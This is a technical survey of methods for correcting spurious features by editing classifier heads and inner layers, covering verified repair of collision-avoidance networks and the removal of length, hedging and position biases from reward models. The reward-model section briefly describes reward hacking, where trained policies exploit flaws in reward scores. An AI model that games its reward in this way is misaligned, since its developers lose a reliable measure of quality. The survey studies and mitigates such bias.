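Many image classifiers now use features from a vision-language model, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. Developers often freeze the model's image encoder and fit only a new head for their task. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested this arrangement on Waterbirds with two such models, CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2.

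Even with better features from CLIP and SigLIP 2, an ordinary linear probe had a worst-group accuracy of only 61.6% and 67.4%, respectively. Deep Feature Reweighting raised these figures to 91.3% and 92.2%, and automatic feature reweighting raised them to 89.1% and 91.3%. All four results are close to the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with a ResNet-50 in 2022.

Zaazou and Thomas also measured how neatly the encoders separate objects from backgrounds. They compared h for a composite picture with the sum of h for the object alone and h for the background alone. On a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction, a mid-sized CLIP model scored 0.82 and SigLIP 2 scored 0.91, while networks trained on ImageNet labels scored between 0.63 and 0.75. This helps explain why a linear head can correct these models so well, but it also means the background remains strongly present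 in h, where an ordinary head can use it.

Whitening can make an ordinary head less likely to use a spurious feature. Holstege and colleagues observe that the usual penalty on a head, the sum of its squared weights, pushes it towards features that vary a lot. If a spurious feature varies five times as widely as a core feature, it needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, so its squared weight is 1/25 as large. In general, the penalty is proportional to v²/λ, where v is the effect on the score of a typical change along some direction and λ is the variance of h in that direction.

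Whitening, the same kind of rescaling that LEACE uses, removes this preference by making h vary equally in all directions before the fit. The result is still an ordinary head on the original h, and whitening only affects which head the fit selects. It requires no group labels and no knowledge of what the spurious feature is.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a probe on ResNet-50 features by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA but not on MultiNLI. When Holstege and colleagues added whitening to Deep Feature Reweighting and automatic feature reweighting, it improved both methods on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The method assumes that the features with the most variance are the spurious ones, which may be false. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words in MultiNLI may not be a high-variance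 feature, and that a classifier may need them to judge some sentence pairs correctly.

A perfect correlation in all the available data is still a serious obstacle. When Zaazou and Thomas removed every exception from both the training and the held-out images, the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary probe fell to 24.5% with CLIP and 21.9% with SigLIP 2. They did not run the two reweighting methods, which need examples from the rare groups. The same frozen encoders were used as before, so h still contained the information about the birds, but there were no examples from which the head could learn which part of h to use.

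The paper's own solution changes the encoder. The method pastes an object onto many random backgrounds and averages the resulting h vectors, so that the backgrounds' effects largely cancel out. It then trains the encoder to produce this average for the object on any background. With this encoder, an ordinary probe reached 91.8% with CLIP and 92.7% with SigLIP 2, even though class and background were perfectly correlated in the probe's training data. Ordinary training on the same composite pictures gave 71.4% and 76.8%.

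This method requires cut-out images of suitable objects and prior knowledge that backgrounds are the problem, and it makes the encoder worse at recognising backgrounds when they matter. Zaazou and Thomas add that it would not work when the spurious feature is part of the object itself. Their example is CelebA, where the spurious feature is the gender of the person in the photograph. On that dataset, training only a new head had raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

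## Correcting a classifier by editing its last-layer weights directly

Last-layer retraining needs examples in which the core and spurious features indicate different classes. The alternative is to find the weights responsible for an error and change only those. This requires little or no new data, but an ordinary head has many weights to search. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, h has 2,048 entries, so the head has more than two million weights.

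### Heads small enough to inspect

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made the search easier by swapping the head for a sparse one, in which most weights are zero. They froze the representation, rescaled every entry of h to have mean 0 and variance 1, and fitted the new head with a method called the elastic net. When the target y is a number, the elastic net minimises

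(1/2N) Σ (w·h + b − y)² + λ[½(1 − α) Σ wⱼ² + α Σ |wⱼ|]

The first sum measures the error over N examples. As in Deep Feature Reweighting, the penalty on |wⱼ| makes the head sparse, and α balances this penalty against the one on wⱼ². For classification, logistic error replaces squared error. Wong and colleagues solved the problem for a series of λ values, which gave heads ranging from all zeros to fully dense. They chose the sparsest head whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

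On ImageNet, the sparse head used about 20 features (entries of h) for each class. The table gives the accuracy in percent of the ordinary and sparse heads, first with all their features and then with only the most heavily weighted features per class (ten for images, five for text).

| Task | Ordinary head | Sparse head | Ordinary, top features only | Sparse, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
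| ImageNet | 74.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 | 69.8 |
| Places-10 (scenes) | 83.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 77.4 |
| Sentiment | 91.5 | 90.4 | 53.1 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 82.3 |
| Insults | 72.7 | 77.1 | 50.0 | 75.8 |

The loss in accuracy was usually small. The table also shows why reading off the largest weights of an ordinary head can mislead. On the sentiment task, the top five features alone did little better than guessing, while the remaining features together reached 91.3% accuracy.

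Wong and colleagues tested whether sparse heads are easier to understand. They showed people visualisations of five features that a head used for some class, along with the features' weights, without telling them the class. Participants then chose which of three photographs the network would rate as most likely to belong to that class. They chose correctly 63% of the time for the sparse head and 36% for the ordinary one, where guessing would give 33%.

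Sparse heads also exposed a fault in Debiased-BERT, a toxicity classifier that other researchers had trained to stop treating mentions of religions, nationalities and other groups as signs of toxicity. Its sparse head treated these words as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic sentences that the classifier had caught made it label 74.4% of them non-toxic with the sparse head and 62.2% with the original dense head. The original classifier therefore had the fault too, but it was hard to see in the weights.

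On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues could correct more than 30% of the sparse head's mistakes by setting a single feature to zero. They chose the feature separately for each image, so this finds the cause of a mistake but doesn't yet repair the classifier. A permanent edit would set the feature's weight to zero for every image, including those where the feature helps.

### SpuFix

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, developed a correction that can stay in place for all images. They looked for *harmful* spurious features, meaning those that make a classifier predict a class even when the object itself is absent. A photograph of a bird feeder, for example, may come out as "hummingbird". Their search works as follows:

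1. For each training image of a class, multiply every entry of h by the class's weight for that entry. The products add up to the class's logit, apart from the bias term.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these products vary most within the class. This splits the logit into a constant plus a contribution αₗ from each component l.
3. For each of the top 128 components, start from a plain grey image and adjust its pixels to increase αₗ. Keep the ten components whose images the network assigns to the class most confidently.
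4. Show a person these images, the five training images with the largest αₗ, and heat maps of the regions responsible. The person marks a component as spurious if they consistently show something other than the class object.

The third step would produce meaningless noise with an ordinary network, so Neuhaus and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes. These features included graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus plants for "koala" and water jets for "fireboat".

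The correction, SpuFix, subtracts the spurious components' contributions from the class's logit whenever they are positive:

new logit = old logit − Σ max(αₗ, 0)

Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder gets a logit of 9 for "hummingbird" and 7 for "bee", and the feeder component contributes 4 of the 9. SpuFix removes that contribution, which lowers the hummingbird logit to 5 and changes the prediction to "bee".

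SpuFix is almost an edit to the final linear layer. Each αₗ is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, so always subtracting it from the class's logit would be equivalent to giving the class a new weight vector and bias. But SpuFix subtracts αₗ only when it is positive, so a class with one spurious component in effect has two weight vectors, the old and the new, and uses whichever gives the lower logit. A single linear head can't do this, even though the correction uses only h and the existing weights.

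To test SpuFix, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, all showing the feature without the class object. They measured how often a classifier assigns the class a higher probability on a genuine image of it than on one of these photographs. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature should score close to 1. SpuFix raised the average score of their ResNet-50 from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost accuracy came from test images that don't show the labelled object, such as "puck" images with no visible puck.

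The gain may be somewhat overstated because Neuhaus and colleagues found the test photographs by ranking millions of images by αₗ, the same quantity that SpuFix cuts.

SpuFix can also be transferred to other classifiers by finding, in each one, the direction that best tracks αₗ on the class's training images. The gains were smaller, with the score rising from 0.882 to 0.907 for VOLO-D5, a large model, and from 0.803 to 0.819 for ConvNeXt-L. Neither model lost accuracy. Pre-training ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset, raised its score much more, to 0.910 without SpuFix. Bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus are separate classes in that dataset, so training rewards a network for telling them apart from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. The additional data may have helped in other ways too.

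In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) present a later method that changes only one weight. They treat a spurious feature as a class. They copy the network, freeze everything except the last layer, and train that layer to recognise the feature. They then use activations and gradients to find the connection that matters most for this class and least for the others, and replace its weight with a calculated value. They report matching or beating earlier methods without using group labels. The copy and the original share only the layers below the last one, so an edit that carries over from one to the other is presumably in those layers.

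### The smallest change that corrects a list of errors

In safety-critical systems, engineers may want proof that a repair works. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for finding the smallest change to a network's weights that corrects every error on a given list of inputs with known right answers. The reasoning is that a small change is less likely to disturb other behaviour. The size of a change is either the largest change to any one weight (the L∞ norm) or the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm).

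The problem is very hard if every weight can change. The output then contains products of unknown weights from different layers, and the activation functions between the layers switch on or off as the weights vary. If only the head can change, h is a fixed list of numbers for each input. Let Δ_y and Δ_c be the changes to the weight vectors of the right class y and a rival class c. The right class scores at least as high as the rival if

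(w_y + Δ_y)·h − (w_c + Δ_c)·h ≥ 0

This condition is linear in the unknown changes, so a linear program can minimise the largest change M. The constraints are one such condition for each input and rival class, and −M ≤ δ ≤ M for every individual change δ. Standard software can solve very large problems of this kind.

In an example from the paper, h is (0, 2) and the two classes have weight vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first class should win, but the scores are −2 and 2. The first entry of h is zero, so only the second weight in each vector affects the scores. Raising that weight from −1 to 0 for the first class and lowering it from 1 to 0 for the second brings both scores to 0. The smallest possible M is therefore 1, and a slightly larger M lets the first class win outright.

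The solution is guaranteed to make the head classify every listed input correctly with the smallest possible change to the head, but this guarantee doesn't cover other inputs.

A watermark here is an unusual image that a developer secretly trains a network to label in a particular way, as proof of ownership. Goldberger and colleagues put 100 watermarks into a small network for reading handwritten digits, then calculated the smallest edits to its last-layer weights that would remove them. The table shows the network's average accuracy, in percent, on ordinary digits after these edits.

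| Watermarks removed | Smallest L∞ change | Smallest L1 change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 97 |
| 1 | 87 | 94 |
| 2 | 79 | 90 |
| 5 | 59 | 86 |
| 25 | 9 | not run |
| 100 | 5 | not run |

As expected, a head edit could remove all 100 watermarks, since h had 150 entries and a linear layer can fit that many arbitrary labels. But the smallest such edit ruined the classifier, so a small change to the weights can evidently cause a large change in behaviour. An edit that minimises the largest change can alter nearly all of the head's 1,500 weights, because changing more weights by up to that amount doesn't raise the maximum. Minimising the sum of the changes concentrates them in fewer weights, and in one case only a single weight changed. This did less damage on average but was less predictable. After the removal of one watermark, accuracy ranged from 56% to 97%.

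### Aircraft collision avoidance

Goldberger and colleagues also tried to repair a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises which way to turn. *Reluplex* (2017) explains that the system's developers had used a large lookup table, and that neural networks were a possible replacement but raised new certification problems. The neural version consists of 45 networks. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The last layer therefore has 250 weights, plus any bias terms.

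Verification software had found that one of these networks broke a safety rule requiring it to advise a weak turn or no turn in certain situations. Goldberger and colleagues wanted the rule to hold in all such situations. They found the smallest edit to the final layer that corrected the known violation, then ran the verifier to look for another. Each time it found one, they solved for the smallest edit that corrected all the violations found so far.

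The loop would have proved that the repaired network obeyed the rule if it had finished, but Goldberger and colleagues stopped it after several days, while the verifier was checking the third edit. The first two edits each changed one weight and the third changed two, all by a few thousandths. The resulting network was correct on the listed violations, but nobody had shown that it was safe. The violations were far apart, which suggests that the fault was widespread.

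Correcting violations one by one is slow when a fault is widespread. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* examines a different rule, which 34 of the 45 networks break, and calculates that one network gives forbidden advice on at least 2.35% of the inputs the rule covers. Even with inputs rounded to three decimal places, that is more than 23,000 violations.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives a method for correcting infinitely many inputs at once. It relies on the network being piecewise linear, which means that the input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function of the input within each one. If the output satisfies a linear requirement at the corners of a region, it also satisfies it everywhere inside, so checking the corners is enough, provided that the repair does not move the regions' boundaries.

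Editing the head never moves the boundaries where hidden neurons switch on or off, because the hidden layers determine them. To make the same method work for other layers, Sotoudeh and Thakur use two copies of the network. One keeps its original weights and determines which neurons are active. The other uses those on-off settings to compute the output, and the repair changes one of its layers. The output then depends linearly on the changes, so the smallest repair is again the solution to a linear program. With extra variables, the program can also minimise the L1 norm, for which Goldberger and colleagues had needed slower verification tools. Repairing an inner layer no longer leaves an ordinary network, since the result needs both copies, but repairing the last layer gives the old network with a new head.

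Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to the same ACAS Xu network. Their software could find the regions only on two-dimensional surfaces, so they chose ten flat slices through the five-dimensional input space. Where the rule allowed either of two pieces of advice, they required the one the network already scored higher, because an either-or condition can't be encoded in a linear program.

Editing the last layer made the network satisfy the rule at every point on all ten slices. The calculation took 21.2 seconds and covered more than 150,000 corner points. The repaired network also gave correct advice on 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside the slices and made no new mistakes on 5,466 inputs that the original network had handled correctly. Fine-tuning the whole network corrected slightly more of these violations but introduced 650 new mistakes.

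The linear program had a solution only for the last layer, so repairing any other single layer could not satisfy the rule on these slices. The last layer could probably meet so many conditions with so few weights because the original layer already met nearly all of them. In a random sample of points from the slices, equal in number to the conditions, the original was wrong on only three. The guarantee does not establish the full safety rule, because it covers only ten flat slices, which have zero volume in a five-dimensional space.

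### Editing layers below the head

Editing an earlier layer sometimes preserved more of a classifier's existing accuracy. Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired a digit classifier that was right on 96.5% of clear images but only 19.5% of foggy ones. They required it to keep the same answer along each of 100 lines from a clear image to a foggy version of it. Editing the last layer raised accuracy on other foggy images by 46.0 points and lowered accuracy on clear images by 5.9. Editing the layer before it raised foggy-image accuracy by 42.9 points and lowered clear-image accuracy by only 2.4, but took 11 minutes instead of 18 seconds. Ordinary fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better overall, with a gain of 60.0 points and a loss of 3.2, but it didn't guarantee that the classifier would meet the requirement. With other settings, fine-tuning gained 37.7 points on foggy images and lost 31.4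 on clear ones.

The smallest repair can be even smaller if several layers are allowed to change. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) gives a toy network in which the smallest single-layer repair is a head edit of size 2.21. A two-layer repair has size 2.11. It changes an early weight by 0.01, which reduces one entry of h from 10 to 0, and one head weight by 2.1.

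A newer argument for editing a deeper layer is that the head has few weights to edit. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the head of a text classifier often has only two to five classes. If h has 768 entries, a two-class head has 1,536 weights, and only the difference between its two vectors affects the decision. A square layer just below the head would have 589,824 weights. Hsu and colleagues edit that layer to correct the classifier's answers on adversarial inputs, which are texts reworded slightly so that their meaning stays the same but the classifier's answer changes.

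An activation function follows the edited layer, so the output is not linear in the weight changes. Hsu and colleagues approximate it as linear and find a small change that corrects the listed errors while preserving the answers on a second list. They then recalculate the approximation and repeat, stopping only when the real network gets every listed error right. The method also gives each corrected input a radius within which its answer cannot change. This radius applies to the vector entering the edited layer, so it doesn't translate directly into a number of changed words.

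In tests on two models, the method corrected every listed error and preserved every listed answer. It beat gradient-based methods by up to 18.8 percentage points on new adversarial inputs. That figure compares different ways of fitting, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from editing below the head. For some models, the procedure also begins by briefly fine-tuning the layer and the head.

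Some corrections belong in an inner layer because they concern a concept that many classes share. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, wanted an ImageNet classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van, replaced the road with snow, and edited an inner layer so that its output for the snow matched its earlier output for the road. In simplified form, the edit is

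W' = W + uzᵀ

where W is the layer's weight matrix and u and z are vectors. For an input k, the layer's output changes by u multiplied by the number z·k. Santurkar and colleagues choose z so that this number is large for snow and small for most other inputs, and then fit u to produce the desired output.

Editing with this single example reduced errors on several kinds of vehicle, while fine-tuning on it did not. The edit had little effect on other snowy scenes such as skiing, where accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images out of 246. In a larger set of artificial tests, editing with three examples from one class often removed more than 20% of the errors in other classes. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

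A head has a separate weight vector for each class, so an example of a police van provides little information about how to change the vector for a fire engine. Removing a "snow" direction from every class's vector would affect all the classes, but only if h represents snow along a consistent direction. It would also remove the influence of snow without replacing it with that of a road.

Santurkar and colleagues also edited CLIP, which labelled household objects as iPods when someone stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on them. Editing an inner layer to process the word like blank paper, again using one example, corrected all of these errors. Fine-tuning several layers corrected many of them, possibly just by making "iPod" a less likely answer in general. But it had side effects, such as lower accuracy on real iPods or a new association between the word and the object in the training example.

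Inner-layer editing has since been applied to language models. *SWEET* (2026) describes a method for reducing their reliance on spurious features in reasoning problems. It estimates a direction d for the spurious feature and replaces the output weights W of selected neurons and attention units with (I − ddᵀ)W, where I is the identity matrix, so those units can no longer add anything along d. This is the same projection that removes a direction from a head, but here the other units can still use d. The method chooses how many units to edit by averaging two accuracies, one of them on the original problems, so closing the gap between the two by lowering accuracy on the original problems does not improve the average.

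## Length, hedging and position biases in reward models

Unlike a classifier's mistakes, a reward model's can spread beyond its own outputs to any language model that developers train on its scores. Reward models are also promising candidates for head edits, because changing the head's single weight vector affects only the scores of responses.

### How a reward model's bias spreads

Developers usually build a reward model from a trained language model by replacing the output layer with a new head that produces one number. They then train it on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a response that a judge preferred and a response that the judge rejected. If r is the reward, the model's estimate of the probability that the preferred response wins is

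σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and training minimises the average of −log of this probability.

With a linear head, the difference in reward is w·Δh, where Δh is h for the preferred response minus h for the rejected one. Each gradient descent step adds a multiple of Δh to w, and the multiple is largest for pairs the model ranks wrongly. If preferred responses are usually longer, the average Δh points partly towards greater length, so w tends to gain weight in that direction. The loss is the same whether the judges wanted longer responses or better ones that happened to be longer.

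The finished reward model then guides the training of a language model, called the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where β sets how strongly the second term holds the policy near its starting point. A simpler use is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Both procedures search for high scores, so they also find flaws that make high scores easy to get. Researchers call this reward hacking.

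In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained through reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, training raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the reward gain remained. The figure was 27% for a set of conversations and 53% for technical questions.

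Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length. An automatic judge preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used. They acknowledge that the judge may favour long answers. Balancing the preference data by length removed the reward model's correlation with length on WebGPT, but the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing.

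### ODIN's second head

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two heads on the same h, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two scores has to rank the preference pairs correctly, and two extra terms in the loss keep the heads apart:

|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length), and |w_Q·w_L|

Here ρ is the correlation over a batch of responses, and w_Q and w_L are the weight vectors of the two heads. The first term encourages a quality score that is uncorrelated with length and a length score that is strongly correlated with length. The second term is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the length head and use only the quality head for reinforcement learning.

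Discarding the length head edits only the final linear layer, replacing w_Q + w_L with w_Q. But Chen and colleagues trained every layer with these losses, so training also changed the representation to separate length from quality. Their result doesn't show that the same split would work on a reward model that was already trained.

In a reward model based on Vicuna-7B, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The model was still right far more often when the preferred response was the longer one (82.4%) than when it was the shorter one (45.4%), compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for an ordinary reward model. Some of the remaining gap may reflect good reasons for preferring longer answers. Length may also still affect the choice between two answers to the same prompt, even though the correlation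 pooled across many prompts is near zero.

### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues edited reward models without retraining them. They studied three newer models from the Skywork series, a newer one from AllenAI, and an older one based on DeBERTa. For each bias, they removed a difference-of-means direction p from h, which is equivalent to editing the head.

Because p is proportional to the difference between the averages of two groups, removing it completely gives both groups exactly the same average reward. This holds only for the examples used to estimate p, and the rewards of individual responses can still differ.

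Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with school maths problems, where short and long answers can be equally correct. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). The table shows the percentage of problems on which each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. An unbiased model would do equally well whether the correct answer was concise or verbose.

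| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa favoured long answers, while the newer models penalised them. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. The same edit works in both cases because it sets the head's weight along p to zero, whether that weight was positive or negative. The edit closed most of the gap in three of the newer models but made no significant difference to Skywork-Llama-8B.

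In DeBERTa, the edit removed the length bias but left the model no better than guessing, because its 83.7% accuracy on verbose answers had come from their length.

Fein and colleagues then applied the directions estimated from maths problems to RewardBench2, a benchmark with many kinds of prompt. The rank correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and response length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. This is the largest improvement they report for length, but the edit could not have much reduced DeBERTa's ability to tell preferred from rejected responses, because it had little to begin with. Before the edit, it gave them almost the same average reward (0.514 and 0.509).

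In the newer models, the correlation on RewardBench2 was already positive, between 0.27 and 0.47, and the edit raised it slightly, most clearly in AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues interpret this as undoing the penalty on long answers. The higher correlation could be an improvement if the better responses in the benchmark tend to be longer, but we can't tell from the correlation alone.

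### Hedging and stated confidence

A reward model that penalizes every expression of doubt will train a policy to sound certain. To measure this penalty, Fein and colleagues compared answers of the form "The answer is X" with the same answers prefixed by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In their ideal ranking, a direct correct answer comes first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

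All five models fell short of this. Hedging the correct answer while leaving the wrong one direct reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On maths questions where both answers were wrong, the four newer models chose the hedged one at most 6% of the time.

Removing the hedging direction almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, leaving a change of −1.8 to +3.6 points, depending on the model. The newer models now chose the hedged wrong answer on 52% to 66% of the maths questions.

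The preferences that remained after the edit partly reflected whether the model's ranking was right. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had originally preferred the direct wording for 99% of the questions it ranked correctly and 87% of those it ranked wrongly. After the edit, the figures were 74% and 23%. The average penalty for hedging had been large enough to mask this signal, and subtracting the penalty exposed it.

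The edit also moved the newer models away from the ideal ranking, which puts direct correct answers above hedged ones. On questions they ranked correctly, these models preferred the direct version at least 85% of the time on every dataset before the edit, and between 56% and 77% of the time after it.

In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues added a stated confidence of "low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label each reward model preferred. They measured the rank correlation between that label and whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. A well-calibrated model would prefer "high" when it was right and "low" when it was wrong. They estimated a direction for each label and removed all the directions at three strengths, where 1 is complete removal.

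| Reward model | No edit | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Complete removal doubled the correlation in both Skywork-Qwen models but cut it by more than half in the two Llama-based models, which had been the best calibrated. In those models, the weight on stated confidence was evidently useful, so the wanted and unwanted signals were entangled. Half-strength removal was safer and helped AllenAI-Llama-8B, though it barely changed Skywork-Llama-8B.

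At strength 1.5, the correlation in the newer models fell almost to zero. With its weight along these directions reversed, the head probably scores low-confidence responses higher nearly everywhere, just as it once did high-confidence responses.

Someone has to choose the strength for each model, and this takes examples with known right answers. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice by using held-out preference data to limit the loss of accuracy.

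### Position

Language models often favour an option because of its place in a list, and Fein and colleagues found this bias in all five reward models. They measured it by moving the correct answer through positions A to D and calculating the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. DeBERTa preferred the last option, while the other four models preferred the first to the last.

On multiple-choice maths, removing the position directions reduced this figure from 27.7 to 4.3 points in DeBERTa. The reduction was much smaller in the newer models, from 10.8 to 7.9 points in AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 17.2 to 16.0 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, and Skywork-Llama-8B did not improve. When the options appeared in a sentence instead, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on maths differed by 24.3 points between the first and last positions, and the edit reduced this difference only to 19.1.

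Fein and colleagues class position with length and hedging as a bias that a linear edit can correct, but the evidence for position is weak outside DeBERTa. This may be because position affects how well the network processes each option. Position would then change the quality signal itself, leaving no constant bonus in h for a head edit to subtract.

### Accuracy and best-of-N selection

The edits at most slightly reduced the models' general ability to rank responses. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 was 70.1% before any edit and after the hedging edit, and 69.3% after the length edit, the position edit or all the edits combined. Fein and colleagues tested whether accuracy had fallen by less than five percentage points. That margin is generous, because the five best models on the benchmark's leaderboard are only about five points apart. With the combined edits, AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 79.8%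 to 77.9% and the best model, Skywork-Llama-8B, fell from 89.4% to 88.9%.

Ranking accuracy does not measure the size of the rewards, which the edits can change. In one Skywork model, the hedging edit shrank the average gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2. Such a change of scale does not affect best-of-N selection, but it matters in reinforcement learning, where a penalty for moving away from the starting model, scaled by β, is subtracted from the reward. With the same β, smaller differences in reward would keep the policy closer to its starting point.

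Fein and colleagues also tested the length edit in best-of-N selection with 64 candidate responses per prompt. They estimated new directions for AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts by comparing the longest and shortest responses to each of 293 prompts, then tested the edit on 512 others. The average absolute correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In an automatic comparison that adjusts for length, the edited model's selections beat the original's for four of the five models, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the win rate was 46.2%, a significant loss.

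On maths problems, average best-of-N accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points, so removing the bias made little practical difference to the stronger models in this test.

An earlier correction adjusts only the reward model's outputs, subtracting the estimated usual reward for each length. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all prompts were pooled. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average correlation had a magnitude of 0.116, slightly worse than with no correction. The same-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-N selection, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

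None of these experiments trained a policy on an edited reward model, so they could miss a new bias that emerges during training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a length penalty. Its responses became shorter as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot always distinguish a successful correction from one that redirects the policy to another bias, because training changes which responses the policy writes.

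### Heads with readable weights

In an ordinary reward model, a single weight in the head has no obvious meaning. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one in which it does. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set. Their model, SARM, is built as follows:

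1. Train a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using the last token of each sentence. For a state with 4,096 entries, there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.
2. Discard all the layers above the middle one, freeze the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, and attach a linear head to them.
3. Train the head and the remaining lower layers on preference pairs.

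The reward is then Σ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the activity of feature i. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature from the texts that activate it. A feature it described as harmful actions and advice had a negative weight, and one it described as ethical considerations had a positive weight.

Changing one wᵢ affects only the responses in which feature i is active, because zᵢ is zero in all the others. An ordinary head edit is less selective, since almost every response has some component along any direction. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant, rewards for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while rewards for all other responses barely changed.

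Editing a feature's weight is selective only if the feature represents what its description suggests. The texts that activated the "ethical considerations" feature included a stock closing line inviting further questions, so raising that weight would also reward boilerplate. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether length or hedging is represented by a few features that an editor could switch off.

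This design did not reduce accuracy. A SARM with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model with 7.5 billion. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with random starting weights, the score fell to 68.4. But the head is easy to edit because they rebuilt and retrained the model around it, so SARM is not a quick way to repair an existing reward model.

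### Length effects that are not straight lines

Many corrections for length assume that each extra word adds the same amount to the reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* by training a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped.

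This does not rule out a head edit. Removing p subtracts a multiple of p·h from the reward, and p·h need not be proportional to the number of tokens. If p·h also flattens at 100 tokens, the edit can remove the whole curve.

The edit can miss part of a length bias when h encodes length along several directions. Suppose one entry of h rises with length up to 100 tokens and then stays constant, while another keeps rising. Comparing answers of 171 and 477 words would reveal only the second entry, so the edit would not remove a bias among short answers that depended on the first.

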